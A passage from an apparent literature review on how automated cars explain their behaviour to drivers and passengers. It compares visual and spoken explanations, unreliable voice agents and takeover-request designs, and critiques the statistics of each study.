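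Situation awareness hardly differed between the three designs, with SAGAT scores of 0.74 for the first and 0.71 for the other two. The third had the highest score on questions about what would happen next but a lower score on understanding the current situation, perhaps because a warning about a car that is not yet visible is harder to interpret.

The later designs did better on usability. Ratings of the information's helpfulness differed significantly between designs (p = 0.017), with the third rated higher than the first. Twelve of the 16 drivers preferred the third design overall, but the second did better than the third on efficiency and satisfaction.

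The workload results are less clear. Questionnaire responses suggested that the constant red icon demanded more attention, and drivers said in interviews that they would have to keep watching a colour that didn't change. But they also said that the extra information in the fuller designs took more effort. Both could be true, since a changing colour may spare the driver some monitoring while each new element adds something to read.

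The researchers matched the red icon to comprehension, the changing colour to projection and the early warning to perception. These matches would be different under the SAT model. An icon that fades to grey shows how dangerous the other car is now, so it isn't a projection. The early warning does more to help a driver anticipate, which fits the third design's higher score on questions about what would happen next.

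This experiment supports early warning more than staging in general. The third design gave drivers information about the other car sooner, but it also gave them more information, so either difference could explain its advantage. The drivers only had to watch until the other car was gone, so the experiment can't show whether any of the designs would have helped them steer away from it.

### Everything at once, or as the situation develops

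*Exploring the impact of display types*, published in August 2025, comes closest to testing a display that shows everything. Eighteen young drivers watched eight-second clips on a desktop monitor with three kinds of simulated windshield display. The first showed little more than the lane lines and the driver's own car. The second redrew all the surrounding traffic in miniature. The third drew its markings directly onto the road scene.

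In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, people who saw the miniature traffic answered only about 24% of the awareness questions correctly in the most complex scene, compared with 64% for the sparse display and 84% for markings on the road. In the scene of medium complexity, people who saw the miniature traffic took about 1.7 seconds to react to the hazard, compared with 0.8 seconds for those who saw markings on the road.

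The first two displays appeared in the same part of the view, so the gap between 24% and 64% is some evidence that showing less can work better on a busy road. But each display was tested in that scene with a different group of only six people. The best display also marked other road users, which suggests that placement matters as well as the amount of information. When a marking is on the car it refers to, the driver doesn't have to match a miniature to the real car.

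None of these experiments compared showing people the same information all at once with showing it in stages. Neither did the 17 earlier experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, which all compared less transparent automation with more transparent automation and so varied how much people saw rather than when they saw it. Chen and colleagues have since varied timing in a 2026 eye-tracking study of windshield takeover requests. For an ordinary lane change, the choice between showing information all at once and showing it in stages still rests mostly on reasoning about the driver's role.

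Staged displays suit a passenger best because they keep the view clear most of the time, and a graphic that has just appeared is easier to notice than a change in a crowded display. If the passenger misses something, the car still handles the situation.

Staged displays are harder to design for a standby driver at automation level 3, who may not be watching the whole sequence. Lane changes typically take about six seconds, according to research cited by Pokam Meguia and colleagues. A driver who looks up from a book three seconds into one will see the arrow, but if the outline around the truck has already disappeared, the display no longer shows the reason for the manoeuvre. The display should therefore keep the reason visible until the manoeuvre is over, even if that means slightly more clutter.

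Staging can hide the car's mistakes from a supervisor at automation level 2. If the display outlines only pedestrians who affect the car's plans, the supervisor can't tell whether the car has detected a pedestrian without an outline and classified them as harmless, or has failed to detect them. Marking every detected pedestrian and staging only the extra symbols, much as a participant in Jansen and colleagues' study suggested, would preserve this distinction but add some clutter.

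## Visual and spoken explanations at three levels of awareness

A driver who is reading a book can miss a graphic on the windshield but still hear a spoken explanation. In a 2022 study, Avetisyan and colleagues wrote explanations for a car's unexpected behaviour, varied how much each one explained, and tested whether hearing them read aloud helped.

### Six puzzling manoeuvres

The 340 participants were licensed American drivers, 39 years old on average, who took part online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They watched six simulated videos of 30 to 45 seconds each, in which an automated car did something that looked odd at first. The car waited a long time to turn left, braked hard to meet a speed limit, changed lanes well before a turn because of heavy traffic, and waited a long time to merge onto a highway. It also stopped at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass, and stopped abruptly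 before a pedestrian came out from behind a bus.

For the scene with the bus, the explanations were:

- **Perception:** "Running pedestrian detected".
- **Comprehension:** the same message, plus "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street".
- **Projection:** both of those messages, plus "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

Three groups each read one of these explanations on the screen before the car acted. Three more groups read the same text while a synthesised voice spoke it, and a seventh group got no explanation. Each group had about 50 people. No group heard the voice alone, so the study can show the effect of adding speech to text but not whether speech could replace text.

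Each of the six videos paused partway through for three multiple-choice questions modelled on SAGAT, for a maximum total awareness score of 18. After each video ended, participants rated their satisfaction with the explanation and their situational trust, meaning their trust in how the car handled that event. They rated workload once, after all six videos, on a version of the NASA-TLX adapted to driving.

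None of the three explanations describes the car's action or the outcome of its manoeuvre. In SAT terms, the study therefore tests how fully a car should explain its reasons (transparency level 2), not whether it should add a projection.

### Why the middle explanation earned the most trust

Participants who received the comprehension-level explanation trusted the car most, but they also reported a higher workload than people with less information.

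| Comprehension level compared with | Situational trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Higher (p = 0.011) | Higher (p = 0.009) |
| Perception level | Higher (p = 0.036) | Higher (p = 0.018) |
| Projection level | Higher (p = 0.047) | No significant difference |

These effects were small. The level of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust and 2% of the variation in workload.

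Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people at the comprehension level worked harder because they were actively interpreting the scene, which also increased their trust. That is plausible, but the projection group read the same two messages plus a third, and its workload was similar to that of people with no explanation. If interpretation takes effort, an extra message shouldn't remove that effort, so the peak in workload may be partly due to chance.

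According to the researchers, the third message brought no further gain because it was redundant. Anyone who knows that a running pedestrian intends to cross can work out what would happen if the car kept going.

The wording may also have lowered trust scores. "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" is meant to justify the stop, but a viewer could read it as a forecast of what the car is about to do. The trust questionnaire adds to the problem because one of its six items is about whether the situation was risky. For the average to measure trust, agreeing with that item has to lower the score. A participant who believed the message could therefore score lower on trust while fully approving of the car's decision to stop. If answers to that item alone changed by 1.5 points, the six-item average would change by a quarter of a point.

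Better awareness doesn't explain the extra trust either. Awareness scores were much higher with all three levels of explanation than with none, but did not differ significantly between the levels. Some of the questions were also close to the captions. In the training video, one question was about what had drawn the viewer's attention, and the possible answers included "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street". Someone who had just read a caption about a pedestrian could answer without having looked closely at the road.

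### What speech adds to text

Adding the voice slightly improved awareness scores (p = 0.040) and had no significant effect on trust. Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that the comprehension level raised trust and workload with or without the voice, but the evidence comes mainly from the groups that only read the text. Among people who also heard the voice, trust at the comprehension level was not significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.131). A direct test of whether the voice changed the effect on trust was not significant either, so these results don't establish that the voice cancelled the benefit. Workload is even harder to compare because only the groups with the voice rated auditory demand, which added an extra item to their averages.

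The voice mattered more for satisfaction. People who only read the text were less satisfied with the projection-level explanation than with the two shorter ones, and less satisfied with it than people who also heard it. The researchers suggest that using two senses makes a long message easier to take in, but that a voice repeating a short caption may be annoying. A designer could reasonably show short explanations only as text and add a voice to the long ones.

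That advice depends on people looking at the screen. The participants had no non-driving task, so they could read every caption. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car agent should speak, notes that a non-driving task changes how people receive explanations in different modalities.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 24 people played a fast-paced game alongside a software agent that explained its actions in either text or speech. Scores were similar, and mental demand was nearly identical (3.12 out of 7 with text and 3.15 with speech), though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference in mental demand. Everyone in the speech group noticed the explanations, but several people in the text group did not notice them until later sessions. Participants' comments suggest that a standby driver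 playing a game at automation level 3 might miss a caption.

Speech is less effective for describing positions. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024), 41 people watched an automated car drive around a simulated racetrack and then tried to copy its route. One group heard both where the car was going and why. Another saw the route as a green line on the track and heard only the reasons. The green-line group improved its position on the track significantly more than a group with no explanation, but the group that heard everything did not. In interviews, people who heard everything described the amount of information as overwhelming and said that phrases such as "move to the left edge" left them unsure. They also had the highest average workload (14.2, against 11.9 for the green-line group), although the differences between groups were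 not significant.

These people were learning to race, which takes more concentration than riding as a passenger. But splitting information between visuals and speech makes sense for an ordinary car, which could draw its path on the windshield and say "waiting for the van to pass".

Newer research on passengers also suggests that spoken explanations can be fairly short. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), blind, partially sighted and sighted people rated their trust at 3.10 with a small amount of spoken information, 3.97 with a medium amount and 3.94 with a large amount. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *What's Happening* that average trust rose by over 8% with a system that combined a map, text and a voice, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the voice.

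### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

An earlier simulator experiment measured driving as well as opinions. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, asked 64 university students to drive a 12-kilometre course with urban, suburban and highway sections. The students steered and controlled their speed themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

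The researchers called these "how" and "why" messages. They correspond well to the car's action (transparency level 1) and the reason for it (level 2), so the experiment covers every combination of those two levels, including the one missing from the truck experiment.

Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car more highly. The paper treats this as greater trust, but the students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. Total ratings averaged 24.32 with a reason and 21.35 without one, a difference of about 0.7 points per word on a ten-point scale.

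Students who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely. They ran over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suspect that the bare announcement made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Among students who were not told about the action, hearing the reason made no difference.

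This was the only one of six driving measures with a significant effect. The published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.011, slightly above the threshold of roughly 0.008 that a strict correction for six measures would set. The result is fairly good evidence against announcing an action without explaining it, but weaker evidence that drivers need both messages rather than the reason alone.

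The supposed drawback of the combined message is also uncertain. Koo and colleagues report that it made drivers feel more anxious, annoyed and frustrated, which they attribute to information overload. They did not measure workload, although Avetisyan and colleagues later cite the experiment as finding that this message produced the highest workload. Even the finding about feelings is hard to check. Koo and colleagues write that higher scores mean more positive feelings, but they report a higher average for the combined message (15.57) than for the messages they describe as better liked (11.75). They may have reported the scores without first reversing them.

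Both studies found that reasons can increase trust, but they differ on how detailed those reasons need to be. "Obstacle ahead" is much like the perception-level explanation "Running pedestrian detected", which did not significantly raise trust in the online study. Perhaps a brief warning is more useful to someone who is steering than to someone watching a video. The explanations in both studies were accurate, so neither study tested how people respond to an agent whose statements may be wrong.

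### Do ratings of a video predict behaviour in a car?

People who trust automation more don't necessarily rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. A message that raises trust by a fraction of a point may therefore not noticeably change what drivers do.

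A spoken explanation can also change what drivers do while barely changing their trust. In the simulator study by Petersen and colleagues, drivers heard "Stopped vehicle ahead" on one drive and, on another, the same warning followed by either "Take control now" or "No action needed". Average trust was nearly the same, at 30.6 and 31.3, but with the longer message drivers took over about 1.9 seconds later and came within 85 metres of the stopped car instead of 130.

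Many drivers were probably waiting for the instruction "Take control now", which came about 9 seconds after the stopped car appeared. Drivers took over at 9.9 seconds on average, and the researchers counted the longer wait as trust. The longer wait reduced drivers' safety margin by a third, an effect that a questionnaire after a video would not have measured.

Only some findings change when a study moves from a simulator to a real car. In *PORTOBELLO*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) took 32 people along the same route twice, once in a laboratory simulator and once in a real car. In the real car, participants wore a headset that added virtual pedestrians to their view of the street. Whenever the situation at a crosswalk was unclear, the car asked the participant whether it was safe to proceed.

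Average trust was similar in the laboratory and on the road (3.52 and 3.71 out of 5), but participants felt safer in the laboratory (4.58 and 4.16). The similarity in trust is hard to interpret because participants knew that a researcher was driving the real car. One admitted forgetting to pretend that an AI was in control.

Decisions were less stable, with 14 of the 32 participants making different choices in their second session. Practice probably explains some of this, since several people who had waited for every pedestrian the first time became less patient. At the first crossing with a pedestrian, 11 participants told the car to go while the pedestrian was about to cross, which led to six virtual collisions. They would presumably have been more careful with real people, so behaviour in a simulator is also an imperfect guide. Bu and colleagues cite a review that found only 44 studies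 comparing simulators with real driving and judged just half of the simulators valid.

Online videos are an inexpensive way to find explanations that confuse or annoy people, but a poor basis for choosing what to tell a driver who may have to brake. People's preferences between messages are very weak evidence about their reaction time or attention to the road.

Ratings matter more in their own right for passengers, but they can still depend on the setting. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations in real moving vehicles. Showing passengers what the car had perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding to cognitive burden, even though the display did not explain why the car behaved as it did. In the online study, the perception-level explanation improved awareness but not trust. The difference could be due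 to the car's movement or the use of graphics instead of captions. Kim and colleagues also compared constant explanations with explanations shown only in risky situations, and concluded that the latter could help passengers who feel overwhelmed.

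## Voice agents that explain themselves when the system is unreliable

Most driving experiments give people accurate explanations, so they can't test trust calibration. Myounghoon Jeon's laboratory at Virginia Tech has run several simulator experiments with unreliable agents at automation level 3. In the first two, a humanoid robot just under 60 centimetres tall sat to the driver's right, described events on the road and asked the driver to take over. The robot's statements were all true for some drivers and often wrong for others.

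"Unreliable" here refers to what the robot said, not to how the car drove. A robot might announce a cyclist when the hazard is a pedestrian, while the car brakes correctly. In Li, Ye and colleagues' fog experiment, by contrast, the car's advice to brake or go straight on was itself sometimes wrong. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) studied what happens to trust when the automation malfunctions. The driver should brake if the car is wrong, but if only the commentary is wrong, the driver should discount it and may have no reason to touch the wheel.

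### Explanations offered or requested

Zang and Jeon (2022), in *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents*, compared two ways of delivering the same information. A proactive robot explained in one message what was happening or what the driver had to do, why it mattered and how the system knew. An on-demand robot gave only the first part, such as "Please take over", and drivers could say "more information" up to twice to hear the rest.

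The scripts drew on the SAT model, but the experiment doesn't isolate the model's levels. Both robots had the same information to give, and the first part was sometimes an instruction and sometimes a hazard ("Pedestrian on road ahead"), which would be a reason in the original model.

The researchers recruited 27 students aged 19 to 30 and analysed data from 25. For 13 of them, everything the robot said was accurate, and for the other 12 only 60% of it was. Everyone drove with the proactive robot first, so that they would know what they could ask the on-demand robot for. Practice could therefore explain any difference between the proactive and on-demand robots, but not differences between the accurate and inaccurate robots, which different people used.

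Drivers with an inaccurate robot scored 64% on SAGAT questions about their surroundings, compared with 81% for drivers with an accurate robot. Scores for understanding and anticipation did not differ significantly. Drivers with the inaccurate robot also rated their effort higher on the NASA-TLX (41.0, against 26.4). Zang and Jeon suggest that the conflict between what these drivers saw and what they heard took up their attention.

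However, reported trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Most participants had never used the simulator and may have started with high expectations. The robot also mentioned some of the system's failures, such as a sensor malfunction, which may have prepared drivers for its mistakes.

A simpler possibility is that some drivers didn't notice the errors, since ratings of the robot's accuracy did not differ significantly either. The groups were also so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

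Drivers found the proactive robot slightly more intelligent (4.04 out of 5, against 3.80) and more competent, but found the on-demand robot warmer. Overall, 84% preferred the proactive one. One driver liked being able to confirm that the system had detected the situation correctly, which is the intended use of transparency in the SAT model. Another said that asking for more information might take too long. Drivers could ask the on-demand robot for more information up to ten times per drive but did so fewer than two times on average, whether or not the robot was accurate. They therefore mostly heard an instruction or warning without an explanation.

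Takeover times did not differ significantly. Of about a dozen measures of takeover performance, only peak sideways acceleration showed a significant effect. When the robot was accurate, this acceleration was higher after the full message than after the short one (1.11 and 0.75 metres per second squared). Both figures are mild, at around a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. When the robot was inaccurate, the acceleration was lower after the full message, but by a smaller margin. Each measure was tested for three effects, so one or two significant results would be unsurprising even if neither reliability nor the type of message mattered.

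### Nine refusals in 240 requests

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) ran a similar experiment with 30 drivers, 15 at each level of reliability. The unreliable robot was 67% accurate because one of its three pieces of information about an event was wrong. Drivers again had the proactive robot first and the on-demand robot second.

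Taylor and colleagues told drivers that they didn't have to obey takeover requests. If a driver ignored one, the car avoided the obstacle anyway. The researchers measured behavioural trust by counting the requests that drivers obeyed, and measured self-reported trust separately with a questionnaire.

This time drivers noticed the errors. They rated the statement "The system was accurate" at 4.87 out of 7 when the robot was unreliable and 5.73 when it was reliable. Reported trust still did not differ significantly (p = 0.17), but this doesn't show that drivers trusted both robots equally. The published statistics imply a difference in trust of about half a standard deviation, which an experiment with 15 people per group would usually fail to detect.

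The behavioural results look more worrying. Drivers obeyed significantly fewer requests from the on-demand robot when it was unreliable (p = 0.035), but reliability made no significant difference with the proactive robot (p = 0.63). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the fuller explanations made it harder for drivers to develop appropriate trust, and suggest giving less information when the system is uncertain. If they are right, giving reasons can make an unreliable agent more persuasive, and adding transparency level 2 could be dangerous.

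The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Across both drives, the 30 participants received 240 takeover requests and refused nine. The published test statistics fit only one pattern of refusals. With the on-demand robot, four drivers in the unreliable group refused one request each, and nobody in the reliable group refused any. With the proactive robot, three drivers in one group and two in the other refused one request each.

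An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for four of 15 drivers against none. The most important comparison is weaker still, because drivers with an unreliable robot refused four requests when it was on-demand and two or three when it was proactive. The supposed effect of the explanations in that group is therefore a difference of one or two refusals.

Drivers who didn't ask the on-demand robot for more also heard fewer false statements. Nine of the 30 never asked at all.

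Zang and Jeon's earlier experiment doesn't settle whether explanations encourage overtrust. Drivers obeyed every request from the inaccurate proactive robot, which fits that concern, but only 84% of requests from the accurate one. That difference is unexpected, since accuracy should not make a robot less convincing. The pattern was also not significant (p = 0.08).

Obeying an unreliable robot was also probably not a mistake. The requests to take over came when the simulated automation had reached its limits, for example in fog or at roadworks, so a driver who heard a false detail about the fog still had good reason to take over. Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Refusing leaves the automation in control, so a driver might refuse out of distrust for the robot or out of confidence in the car.

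Drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over when the robot was unreliable and 1.54 seconds when it was reliable, a significant difference. In the extra 0.91 seconds, a car travels about 13 metres at 50 km/h and 33 metres at 130 km/h. Taylor and colleagues think drivers were checking the road before they acted. That would be sensible with a robot known to make mistakes, but it delays the takeover when the request is genuine. The fuller explanations did not significantly change takeover time.

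After taking over from an unreliable robot, drivers reached a higher top speed when the robot was proactive (about 90 km/h, compared with 85 km/h). The researchers attribute this to the confidence drivers gained from its explanations. The order of the drives could also explain the difference, since the proactive drive always came first.

### Did trust follow reliability?

In the second experiment of Zang's (2023) thesis, *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance*, 53 people drove with a voice agent that used scripts based on the SAT model to give a small, medium or large amount of information. Each person received one amount but experienced both a reliable and an unreliable agent.

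Drivers did best with the medium amount when the agent was reliable. They had higher cognitive trust (roughly, the belief that the system is competent), lower workload, and better situation awareness. The medium amount had none of these advantages when the agent was unreliable. A display that performs best in a test with accurate information may therefore lose its benefits when the information is wrong.

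This is the best evidence of calibration in the three experiments, because the medium amount raised trust only when the agent was reliable. But Chen and colleagues predicted a stronger result, that transparency would lower trust in an unreliable system.

None of the experiments shows that transparency made drivers rely less on an agent that was wrong. They also do not establish the opposite concern, that explanations raise trust whether or not the agent is right. In the first two experiments, drivers did not report significantly more trust in the proactive robot than in the on-demand one.

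Takeover time doesn't resolve the question either. Zang found that drivers took over more slowly when the agent was reliable, whereas Taylor and colleagues found they were slower when it was unreliable. Drivers might respond slowly because they trust the agent and see no hurry, or because they doubt it and want to check. Researchers would need to know where drivers were looking during the delay to tell these explanations apart.

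Trust questionnaires may also combine reactions that change independently. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, an experiment with 48 students at the same university, linked emotional trust to both the driver's mood and the agent's reliability. A happy driver may therefore report more trust in an agent without knowing any more about its accuracy.

A better test would include enough unnecessary takeover requests and unannounced hazards to compare displays. Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou included one of each in their Tetris experiment. A driver who obeyed an unnecessary request because the agent gave a convincing but false reason would be trusting the agent too much.

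More information can have drawbacks even when it is accurate. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wang, 2024), a dissertation from the same laboratory, 39 drivers tried three voice agents. The agents adapted to whether the driver or the automation was in control. Drivers preferred more information, but it seemed to slow their response to hazards.

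### The same errors on a screen

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 online participants short simulated drives, each in three versions. The car drove properly and identically in all three, but the explanation it spoke and displayed on a dashboard screen changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave a false reason by replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. The third also got the action wrong, with "Merging right" instead of "Braking".

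| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, 0–10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0–10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, 0–10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the three versions was significant. Unlike the drivers in the simulator, these participants clearly adjusted their stated trust and preferred reliance according to how accurate the explanations were. But they saw all three versions of the same event, which made the errors hard to miss and probably enlarged the effect. Someone who hears one explanation once, while looking for the hazard, is much less likely to spot a mistake.

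Participants became less confident in the driving, although it was flawless every time. This was a misjudgment in the study, but it might be reasonable in a real car. If a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its sensors may have misidentified the person, and the next mistake could matter. Participants seem to have reasoned somewhat like this, since their confidence was a further 0.45 points lower when the false action would have caused an accident had the car carried it out.

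People also tolerate an occasional error in the explanations. Omeiza and colleagues compared a drive in which 1 of 22 spoken explanations was wrong with one in which 12 of 24 were wrong. With a single error, passengers felt about as safe (4.93 out of 7) as they did with vague explanations that hid every error (4.89). When half the explanations were wrong, perceived safety fell to 3.86. Passengers' stated wish to take control did not differ significantly between the two error rates. The car drove safely throughout, so these passengers too were reacting to the quality of the explanations.

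Kaufman and colleagues always presented the text and the voice together, so their results can't show which mattered more. A false explanation, whether shown or spoken, will probably damage trust once the driver notices it. Drivers may be more likely to notice it on a screen, at least with graphics drawn over the road, because they can compare an outline with the object beneath it. Spoken words disappear, so drivers have to remember them while searching the scene.

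The findings on proactive and on-demand information are less likely to carry over to screens. To get a reason from the on-demand robot, a driver had to say a phrase and wait for the answer, which few drivers want to do during a takeover. A screen could show the instruction in large type with the reason underneath, so a driver already looking at it could read the reason at a glance or ignore it.

Some effects may come from the robot rather than its speech. In an earlier experiment with 24 drivers, Wang found that robots caused more visual distraction than other voice agents, so a plain voice or a screen might not produce the same results.

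### Where the explanation comes from

How a driver should interpret a wrong explanation depends on how the car produced it. In the position paper *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) points out that the talking agent in a car is usually separate from the system that drives. In the simplest arrangement, the agent observes what the car does and infers the reasons, much as a passenger might. A more closely connected agent would receive some of the driving system's data, such as which parts of the camera image influenced a decision. The agent could also be part of the driving system itself.

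In the first arrangement, the agent is guessing, so whether its explanation is right or wrong is only weak evidence of whether the car has understood the road. Because the agent sounds like the car, people may mistake its guesses for reports from the driving system. Full integration would make the explanations more informative, but Hardin warns that it could also let passengers influence the driving. A passenger who complained that the car was too cautious might cause it to cut off other traffic.

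Giving the driving system and the entertainment system separate voices doesn't seem to be enough to change trust. Hardin describes an experiment that tried this and found no significant difference. The paper instead proposes telling some participants how closely the agent is connected to the driving system and measuring how their trust changes.

The Virginia Tech experiments resemble the first arrangement, because the researchers wrote the false statements and the car's driving did not depend on them. Drivers could learn from the errors that the robot was unreliable, but not when the car was about to fail. To test whether transparency helps drivers anticipate a failure, researchers would need the same fault to affect both the explanation and the driving. For example, if a simulated car mistook a stopped truck for an overhead sign, they could compare how soon drivers braked when shown "Overhead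 sign" and when given no reason.

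## Takeover requests that say what, why and how

Even an accurate explanation takes time to read, and a driver may be only seven seconds from the hazard when the takeover request arrives. Seven seconds is a common time budget in takeover research, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Drivers take over in about 2.7 seconds on average, but some need much longer. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which leave an average of 6 seconds between the takeover and the hazard. Together, these averages come to nearly 9 seconds, so a 7-second budget leaves little time for reading.

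### What a reason costs and what it saves

A driver who is reading a book has to notice the request, take in the message, look up, find the hazard and decide what to do before they can brake or steer sensibly. The manoeuvre then has to fit into the time left. A reason makes the message longer, but it can shorten the search, because a driver who has read "Stopped car, left lane" knows where to look. The reason saves time only if it shortens the search by more than the extra reading takes.

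The times in this example are invented. The budget is 7 seconds, and the reason takes an extra 0.8 seconds to read.

| Step | Hard-to-spot hazard, request only | Hard-to-spot hazard, with reason | Obvious hazard, request only | Obvious hazard, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Read it | 0.4 s | 1.2 s | 0.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Find the hazard | 2.0 s | 0.8 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
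| Decide and start to act | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Left for the manoeuvre | 3.3 s | 3.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.2 s |

Giving the reason saves the driver 0.4 seconds when the hazard is hard to spot but adds 0.6 seconds when it is obvious. With only 3 seconds to respond, the driver would be too late for the hard-to-spot hazard with or without the reason, so the reason would have to come before the request.

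In practice, the steps overlap. A driver can listen to a spoken reason while searching the road, and an outline around the hazard shows the reason and the location at a glance. Some drivers will brake first and look for the reason afterwards.

### One message at a time

A designer could try to reduce the effort of reading the messages by showing them one after another. Chen, Li and Chen tested this in their August 2026 eye-tracking study of windshield requests, which recast the transparency levels as what, why and how. In the staged version, the request to take over appeared at once, the cause after 1.5 seconds and the recommended manoeuvre after 3 seconds. Each message stayed until the 7 seconds ended. The other version showed all three from the start.

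The researchers also compared still graphics with moving ones, in which icons pulsed, text changed colour and the recommended path flowed forwards. Twenty-one drivers aged 20 to 30 watched all four combinations on a desktop monitor, once with a broken-down vehicle ahead and once with roadworks. The table averages the still and moving versions.

| Measure | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first look at the messages | 1.21 s | 0.60 s |
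| Number of fixations (moments when the eye rests) on the messages | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.27 s | 0.21 s |
| Usability rating, 0–100 | 69.9 | 78.3 |
| Rated understanding of the car's intentions, 1–7 | 5.11 | 5.36 |

All of these differences were significant, but staging led to a faster first look only with still graphics, where it cut the time from 1.48 to 0.28 seconds. With moving graphics, the time was about 0.93 seconds with or without staging. Movement therefore didn't attract attention sooner overall, but it held people's gaze slightly longer.

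The study measured attention and opinions, not takeover quality. Participants had no wheel or pedals to use, and the researchers asked them only to watch. They had no other task, so they were presumably already looking at the screen when the request appeared. A driver reading a book would probably take longer to look up.

Fewer fixations could mean that staging made the messages easier to take in, but the researchers acknowledge that there was also less to look at during the first three seconds. Multiplying the number of fixations by their average length gives about 1.7 seconds of viewing time when the messages appeared together and 0.7 seconds when they appeared in stages. That is very little time for three messages. The researchers didn't analyse each message separately, so they can't rule out that some participants never read the last one.

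The ratings are also weak evidence of understanding. One of the three questions about the car's intentions asked whether the information came in an order that matched the participant's thinking, which favours a display designed around that order.

The timing would also be a problem in a real takeover. The recommended manoeuvre appears after 3 seconds, but the average driver in Liang and colleagues' review started to brake or steer within 2.7 seconds. Many drivers would therefore choose a manoeuvre before the car advised one, and late advice to move right could confuse someone already steering left. Showing the manoeuvre before the cause, which this study did not test, would fit the original SAT model's suggestion that reasons can come later when time is short.

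### Naming the hazard in the request

*Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested message wording in a simulator study that required drivers to act. Thirty-one people approached an accident on an otherwise empty road and had 7 seconds to respond. Two of the four messages mentioned the accident, as in "An accident ahead, slowing down = fewer collisions", and the other two did not. Within each pair, one message described the benefit of slowing down and the other described the harm of not doing so.

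Drivers took over about 0.9 seconds sooner when the message named the accident. Based on the published standard error, the plausible range is roughly 0.1 to 1.6 seconds, so the true benefit could be very small or larger than any time lost to reading the message.

There are two other reasons for caution. When the message didn't mention the accident, the experimenter pressed the brake to imitate a car slowing down by itself. Drivers may have waited longer because the car already seemed to be dealing with the problem. The comparison message, "Slowing down = fewer collisions", was also unusually unhelpful because it didn't ask drivers to take over. A plain "Take over" might have worked just as well as naming the accident.

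Whether a message described benefit or harm had no significant effect on takeover time. Messages about harm made drivers more irritated and annoyed, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and drivers thought less of these messages. There seems to be little point in making a request sound threatening. The study did not measure how well drivers handled the car after taking over.

Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, measured both the speed and smoothness of takeovers. Their 40 participants, half of them wearing earplugs and headphones that played noise, rode at about 97 km/h towards roadworks that blocked the middle lane. The request was an icon, a seat vibration or both. It was either a plain alert, an instruction to move left or right, or information about which side a car was approaching from. The approaching car is a constraint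 on the manoeuvre, like the van in the stopped-truck example.

Drivers reacted to the plain alert in 1.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.61 for the instruction and 1.58 for the information. A car at that speed travels about 3.5 metres in the extra 0.13 seconds that drivers took to react to the information. By the time drivers started to steer, the overall difference between the three kinds of message was no longer significant.

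The information seems to have been worth the delay when the request used both the icon and the vibration. Peak acceleration from braking and steering averaged 9.1 metres per second squared after the plain alert, 8.1 after the instruction and 7.6 after the information. All three are abrupt, but 9.1 is close to the limit of a tyre's grip on a dry road. Chu and colleagues suggest a plain alert when the takeover is most urgent and an informative one when there is more time.

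That advice is sensible, but the benefit depends on how the car delivers the message. A reason or an instruction that drivers have to decode can easily hinder them more than it helps. The informative request produced rougher manoeuvres with vibration alone than with an icon, and drivers who had to work out a direction from vibrations took 2.9 seconds to start steering.

Earlier comparisons of instructions and information also disagree about which is faster. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, found that people responded only about 0.04 seconds faster when told in advance whether they would have to change lanes or speed. Participants watched driving videos and pressed buttons, and the benefit shrank when an unrelated word task interrupted them.

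### What the Delft review found

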